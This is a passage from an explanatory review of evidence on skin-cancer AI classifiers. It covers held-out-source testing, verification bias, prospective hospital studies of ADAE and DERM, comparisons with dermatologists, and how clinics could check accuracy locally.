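- The number of cases and the sensitivity for each diagnosis, along with the score of a program that always gives the most common one. Pınar and colleagues recommend this baseline, which had an accuracy of 35% on their Barcelona images.
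- The positive predictive value at the prevalence expected in the intended clinic, which may be far from the prevalence in the test set.
- A calibration curve for the probability of malignancy, before and after any recalibration, and the cases used to recalibrate.
- The classifier's answers for diseases it did not train on, and the share of familiar diseases that it wrongly calls unfamiliar.
- The share of cases it answers, its errors on them, and the number of cancers among both the answered and the referred cases, for each skin tone where the numbers allow. Lee and colleagues plotted accuracy against coverage for their emergency-department network, together with a calibration curve, using the 100 pictures from the outside hospital.
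- How often the decision changes between photographs of the same lesion.

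## What held-out-source results show about use in clinics

A test on a held-out source measures how well a classifier sorts images from a source it was not trained on. It does not show that the classifier would be accurate on every clinic patient, that doctors would make better decisions with it, or that patients would be better off. There is less evidence at each of these steps. The melanoma classifier ADAE found 92% of melanomas at seven German hospitals, but the share of other lesions it did not flag as melanoma ranged from 33% to 80%. In a Dutch trial of nearly 20,000 people, free access to a skin app did not raise the number of skin cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year.

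### Four claims and the evidence they need

People who call a classifier "validated" may mean any of four things:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It classifies stored images from a new source accurately | A test on images from a held-out source |
| It is accurate on the patients of a clinic | A test on consecutive patients, counting failed images and following up lesions that nobody biopsied |
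| Clinicians make better decisions with it | A comparison of decisions with and without it, preferably with random assignment |
| Patients fare better | A randomised trial that counts outcomes such as late-stage cancers and unnecessary biopsies |

Results from a held-out source support only the first claim. Each later claim can be false even if the earlier ones are true. For example, doctors may ignore an accurate classifier, or it may help them find more cancers that would never have caused harm.

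Failure at the first step is still useful. *Generalizability and usefulness of artificial intelligence* describes a test of algorithms on Danish images, including simulated triage. The algorithms marked 92.7% of the lesions as suspicious, with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 8.2%. They would have spared only about one in twelve harmless lesions from further examination, and the researchers learned this without involving patients.

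In a prospective study, researchers plan the test first and then collect cases as patients arrive. Such a study does not always use a held-out source, because it can take place at a hospital that supplied training images. Most tests on held-out sources use existing images, so they are not prospective.

### What stored images leave out

A stored collection contains only pictures that somebody took and kept, so it may leave out images that a classifier could not analyse. In *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026) followed the first three months of DERM, a commercial classifier, at a hospital trust in north-west England. DERM could not analyse images of 208 of the 1,230 lesions (17%). A test that drops such cases measures performance only on lesions whose images the classifier can analyse.

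Many lesions never reach DERM. The trust does not use it for patients who are under 18 or have four or more lesions. It also excludes lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 centimetres, hidden by hair or tattoos, or on the palms, soles or genitals. Someone also has to decide which of a patient's moles to photograph, and a classifier cannot detect a melanoma that nobody photographed.

Tests on stored images also cannot measure how doctors would respond to a classifier's output. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a survey in which 76% of dermatologists said a malignant result would make them more likely to biopsy a lesion they had thought benign. But 73% said a benign result would not make them less likely to biopsy a lesion they suspected was malignant. These answers suggest that doctors respond more to a malignant result than to a benign one. A classifier's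 overall effect on the number of biopsies also depends on how often it labels a lesion malignant when the doctor thinks it is benign, and how often the reverse happens.

### How testing only biopsied lesions distorts the scores

Verification bias arises when researchers confirm the diagnosis for some cases but not others, and the choice depends on how suspicious the case looked. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 lesions, 25 of them melanomas. Doctors biopsy 100 lesions, including 20 of the melanomas. The classifier does well on lesions that look harmless and worse on the ones that worried the doctors:

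| | Biopsied | Not biopsied | All lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 18 of 20 | 1 of 5 | 19 of 25 |
| Benign lesions left alone | 40 of 80 | 850 of 895 | 890 of 975 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Specificity | 50% | 95% | 91% |

A test on the biopsied lesions would give a specificity of 50%, when the true figure for the clinic is 91%. It would also give a sensitivity of 90% instead of 76%, because it leaves out the melanomas that the doctors missed, and the classifier missed most of those too.

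Counting every unbiopsied lesion as benign corrects only one of these errors. In the example, this rule would give the correct specificity of 91%, but sensitivity would still appear to be 90%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma* (İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that uses this rule. The dataset, SLICE-3D, has about 400,000 lesions cropped from whole-body photographs.

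The distortion is worst when the classifier's output determines who gets a biopsy. If doctors biopsied only the lesions it flagged, its sensitivity among biopsied lesions would be 100% and its specificity 0%, regardless of its true accuracy.

Tests of the newest models can have the same limitation. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (2026), the dermatologist Magnus Lynch used images of 200 biopsied lesions from MILK10k to test two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and an older network fine-tuned on public skin images. The general-purpose models each diagnosed 42% of the lesions correctly, and the older network diagnosed 62% correctly. Half the lesions were cancers or precancers by design, so these figures don't predict accuracy on the moles that people ordinarily show a doctor.

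### Stored images with a more realistic mix

Most studies comparing doctors with classifiers have used a few common diagnoses. *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (Anriot, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 cases that included rare and atypical lesions. Luc Thomas, who led the study with Anriot, says in *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (HMP Global Learning Network) that earlier tests had seemed unfair to doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation.

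The 652 physicians took 1,092 tests of 100 cases each. The researchers compared them with an older convolutional network and two versions of the foundation model PanDerm. One version received only dermoscopic images, and the other also received photographs and patient details. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* adds the score for beginners:

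| | Accuracy over nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |

Using only dermoscopic images, PanDerm did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience. When the task was only to decide whether a lesion was malignant, PanDerm had a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so at that threshold it missed about three cancers in ten. The physicians had a specificity of 65% and a balanced accuracy of 0.65, which implies an average sensitivity of about 65%, although the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity of all. PanDerm's advantage therefore came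 mostly from fewer false positives.

Adding photographs and patient details lowered PanDerm's accuracy by six points. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect a distribution shift, because PanDerm had trained on close-up photographs and the test photographs were taken from further away. The cancers that both versions missed were often on the hands and feet, and cancers there may be too rare in public training data.

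The study tests the first claim better than most studies do, but it does not test the second. The physicians judged pictures without seeing the patients, and their mistakes had no consequences. Most of the physicians were French, and few of the patients had dark skin. Because the researchers deliberately included rare tumours, both physicians and classifiers could be more accurate on routine cases.

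### Accuracy on patients as they arrive

*Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) tested ADAE at eight German university hospitals. Between April 2021 and March 2023, dermatologists enrolled 1,716 adults with 1,910 lesions they suspected were melanoma. They took six dermoscopic images of each lesion, varying the angle and lighting, and then removed it for a pathologist to examine. ADAE averaged its scores over the six images. It had been trained only on public images from the ISIC challenges, whose known contributors include no German hospital.

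The researchers used hospital 8 to set the threshold, aiming for a sensitivity of at least 85%, and tested ADAE on the other seven. The comparison is with the diagnosis that the dermatologist recorded after examining the patient:

| Hospital | Melanomas | Other lesions | ADAE, AUROC | ADAE, sensitivity | ADAE, specificity | Dermatologists, sensitivity | Dermatologists, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
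| 1 | 245 | 322 | 0.90 | 91% | 63% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 55 | 210 | 0.92 | 89% | 73% | 71% | 82% |
| 3 | 39 | 27 | 0.78 | 90% | 33% | 92% | 59% |
| 4 | 123 | 92 | 0.94 | 96% | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| 5 | 31 | 75 | 0.93 | 90% | 80% | 77% | 83% |
| 6 | 67 | 109 | 0.89 | 88% | 66% | 72% | 76% |
| 7 | 93 | 83 | 0.93 | 96% | 69% | 82% | 80% |
| All seven | 653 | 918 | 0.92 | 92% | 67% | 73% | 83% |

The melanoma counts come from the supplement to the preprint *Clinical Melanoma Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The published table lists three of them for the wrong hospitals, as the sensitivities and the totals for each camera type show.

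The classifier ADAE's sensitivity held up at every hospital, but its specificity fell at hospital 3. That hospital used the same dermatoscope and phone as hospitals 1 and 2, so the equipment is an unlikely cause. Its patients were slightly older, and more of them had very light skin. The dermatologists' specificity was also lowest there, which suggests that its lesions were harder to judge, but ADAE's specificity fell further.

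The evidence for the headline result, that ADAE had higher balanced accuracy than the dermatologists (79.8% against 78.1%), is weak. Heinlein and colleagues report a p-value of 4 × 10⁻¹⁴⁵, but it seems to come from comparing 1,000 resampled copies of the same data, and more copies would have made it smaller. A paired calculation from their counts gives a difference of 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.2, which includes zero. The study does show clearly that ADAE flagged more melanomas and more harmless lesions than the dermatologists did.

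The dermatologists correctly diagnosed 479 of the 653 melanomas (73%), but they removed all 653 because removal was a condition of the study. Even the melanomas they misdiagnosed were therefore treated. Using ADAE to decide which lesions to remove would have spared 618 harmless ones but left 51 melanomas in place.

If a lesion counts as suspicious when either ADAE or the dermatologist flags it, sensitivity is 95.4% and specificity is 59.4%. If both must flag it, sensitivity is 70.1% and specificity is 90.7%. Heinlein and colleagues suggest that combining the two would beat either alone, with a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 90.7%, but neither rule gives both figures.

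*Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) left ADAE's results out of its analysis of 11 prospective studies because researchers ran ADAE on the images afterwards and dermatologists did not see its scores. The classifiers in the analysis had a pooled sensitivity and specificity of 80.9% and 75.6%, almost the same as dermatologists, but sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100%. Nine of the 11 studies admitted only lesions that were pigmented or already under suspicion, so the pooled figures are weak evidence of how classifiers would perform on ordinary patients.

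Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) ran ADAE's other prospective test, PROVE-AI, in New York and New Jersey and reported it in *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*. They enrolled 435 patients of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center whose dermatologists had decided on a biopsy to rule out melanoma. They set the threshold beforehand, at the score that gave 95% sensitivity on test images from the 2020 ISIC challenge, and calculated that 86 melanomas would be enough to show whether sensitivity exceeded 90%.

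ADAE flagged 92 of 95 melanomas, or 96.8% (95% interval 91.1% to 98.9%), and did not flag 190 of 508 other lesions, or 37.4%. Its AUROC was 0.857, which Chiou and colleagues compared with its 0.82 on MIDAS. But Memorial Sloan Kettering was not a held-out source, because it had supplied some of the images used to set the threshold.

The dermatologists chose which patients to approach, so they might have left out some kinds of lesion. Marchetti and colleagues checked this by running ADAE on 408 similar lesions that the dermatologists had biopsied but not enrolled. The AUROC was 0.862, so the way patients were chosen had made little difference.

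Differences between dermatologists were much larger. Among the five who enrolled most of the lesions and had biopsied at least one melanoma or benign lesion, ADAE's specificity ranged from 0% to 45%. It flagged all 27 of one dermatologist's benign lesions. Trained technologists took the pictures at every site, so the most likely reason is that the dermatologists biopsied different kinds of lesion. A classifier's score at a hospital can therefore change when the dermatologists there change.

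The DERM study is the closest of these prospective studies to routine use, because DERM was already part of the referral pathway. Earnshaw and colleagues report a sensitivity of 95.3% and a specificity of 21%, both based on 353 biopsied lesions. These percentages imply 148 cancers and 205 benign lesions, of which DERM had cleared 43. Another 669 lesions with a DERM diagnosis had no biopsy, and DERM had apparently marked 276 of those for discharge. If all 669 were benign, specificity was at least 319 of 874, or 36%. Any cancers among the 276 would lower the sensitivity.

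At this trust, a dermatologist reviews the images before DERM's discharges take effect. Of 311 lesions that DERM would have discharged, the reviewers sent 80 to a clinic, where doctors found four cancers: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma. DERM also labelled an invasive melanoma as an actinic keratosis. That patient still got an appointment, but a trust that gives such lesions low priority might have delayed the appointment. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM nonetheless came into use across 18 NHS trusts in south-east England in October 2026, and that it discharges patients there without review by a dermatologist.

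### Clinicians' decisions

Marchetti and colleagues also asked the dermatologists in PROVE-AI to estimate the probability of melanoma before and after seeing ADAE's score, and to say what they would do if they could reconsider. The AUROC of their estimates rose from 0.780 to 0.816. They would have skipped the biopsy for 175 of the 603 lesions, which would have avoided 171 biopsies of benign lesions but missed four melanomas, all invasive.

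One dermatologist accounted for 141 of the 171 spared biopsies, and another for all four missed melanomas, three of which ADAE had flagged. Two dermatologists who had enrolled dozens of lesions between them would still have biopsied every lesion, malignant or benign. The average effect of showing doctors a score may therefore apply to very few of them.

Every patient in the study had already agreed to a biopsy, so seeing a score could only lead a dermatologist to decide against one. The study therefore could not test whether scores would prompt biopsies of melanomas that dermatologists would otherwise have left. The new decisions were also hypothetical, since all the lesions were biopsied anyway.

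Randomised trials would give stronger evidence, and Marchetti and colleagues call for them. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues could include only one prospective study of dermatologists working with a classifier. In that study, the dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 84.2% on their own to 91.9% with the classifier, and their specificity rose from 72.1% to 83.7%. These results favour the third claim, but the study had only 38 melanomas.

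Online experiments are easier to run but less like clinical practice. According to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, PanDerm's developers recruited 41 users of a training website and showed them images in batches of ten, with two melanomas in each. Doctors who know that a fifth of the cases are melanomas may trust a warning more than they would in a clinic where almost none are.

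### Patients' outcomes

The Dutch trial is the largest test of the fourth claim. The researchers offered some members of a health insurance plan free access to an AI skin app and compared them with members who had no access. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports that the two groups had similar rates of skin cancer diagnosis after a year, but people with the app made more visits for benign lesions.

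A year may be too short to see a benefit, and a count of diagnoses does not show whether doctors found the same cancers earlier. The result also comes from an app used by the public, so it does not show what effect a classifier has in a dermatology department. Still, it is evidence that a tool can create work without clearly increasing the number of cancers found.

For hospitals, the best evidence so far is about waiting times. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) compares the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis at 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage. The share fell at some trusts and rose at others, with no consistent improvement. Because the study was not randomised, other changes at a trust could explain its result, but a large and general benefit would probably have been visible.

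More evidence may come from a primary care trial of a system called Dermalyser. Clinical Trials Finder lists the trial as recruiting, with about 30 centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia. The trial assigns whole centres at random, so doctors cannot apply what they learn from the system to patients in the comparison group.

### What reporting guidelines and regulators ask for

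Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose but don't set a standard that a classifier has to meet. STARD 2015, a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, requires researchers to state where and when they recruited patients, whether the patients were consecutive, and whether they chose the threshold in advance. It also covers missing data, inconclusive results and a diagram of how many patients dropped out at each stage, but no item requires testing at a second hospital.

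Heinlein and colleagues completed this checklist for the ADAE study and marked several items as not applicable, including the diagram, the handling of inconclusive results and study registration. The diagram would have shown how many eligible patients the hospitals did not enrol, which matters for the second claim.

Two newer guidelines cover prediction models built with machine learning. Sonune, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, explain that TRIPOD+AI is for reporting studies of these models and PROBAST+AI is for judging the studies' risk of bias and whether they apply to the intended patients. Their review adapts both guidelines and counts a study as stronger evidence only if it splits data by patient and tests on independent data. A test on stored images from one new source can meet that standard.

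In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to keep training and test data independent, and to consider whether shared patients, equipment or sites could link them. Another is to monitor models after release. The principles include no minimum number of hospitals for testing.

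### Broad testing first, or checks at every clinic?

Some researchers want broad external validation before anyone uses a classifier on patients. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues call for larger studies at many centres with unselected patients. The best argument for this is that a single clinic cannot measure sensitivity precisely in a reasonable time. Hospital 3 in the ADAE study collected 39 melanomas in up to two years. ADAE found 35, which is compatible with a true sensitivity from 76% to 96%. The seven hospitals together had 653 melanomas, which narrows the interval to between 90% and 94%. If every clinic starts using a classifier and gathers its own evidence, many patients could go home with a melanoma before anyone notices a problem.

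Others argue that no amount of testing elsewhere replaces checks at the clinic itself. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* takes this view because the effect differed so much between trusts. Hospital 3's results also support it. Specificity there was 33%, which no one would have expected from the other six hospitals, where it ranged from 63% to 80%. The prediction formula for a new source, applied to all seven hospitals, gives a sensitivity of 83% to 100% at the next hospital, but a specificity of 26% to 100%. Even these ranges assume that the next hospital is another German university hospital. Classifiers also change. One study in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues had to report DERM's results separately for two versions because the software was updated during the study.

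Measuring a classifier's sensitivity to melanoma requires pooled data from many hospitals, because melanomas are rare and missed ones are discovered late. But a single hospital can measure its own specificity, share of failed images and number of extra appointments within weeks or months. At hospital 3, ADAE cleared 9 of 27 harmless lesions (33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 52%). Even with so few lesions, the whole interval is well below the 67% for all seven hospitals, so a short local check would have caught the problem.

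Such a check could go as follows:

1. Run the classifier on consecutive patients without showing doctors the results, and count the lesions that it cannot process.
2. Compare its answers with the final diagnoses, including follow-up of lesions that doctors decided not to biopsy.
3. Begin using it with a dermatologist reviewing every discharge.
4. Track the share of lesions flagged and the share of those that prove malignant, and repeat the first two steps after a change of camera, software or referral rules.
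5. If the clinic stops reviewing every discharge, have a dermatologist re-examine a random sample of them, and search cancer records later for the rest.

The sample in the last step has to be large. If a dermatologist re-examines 300 discharged lesions and finds no cancer, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that discharges 10,000 lesions a year would miss 100 skin cancers a year.
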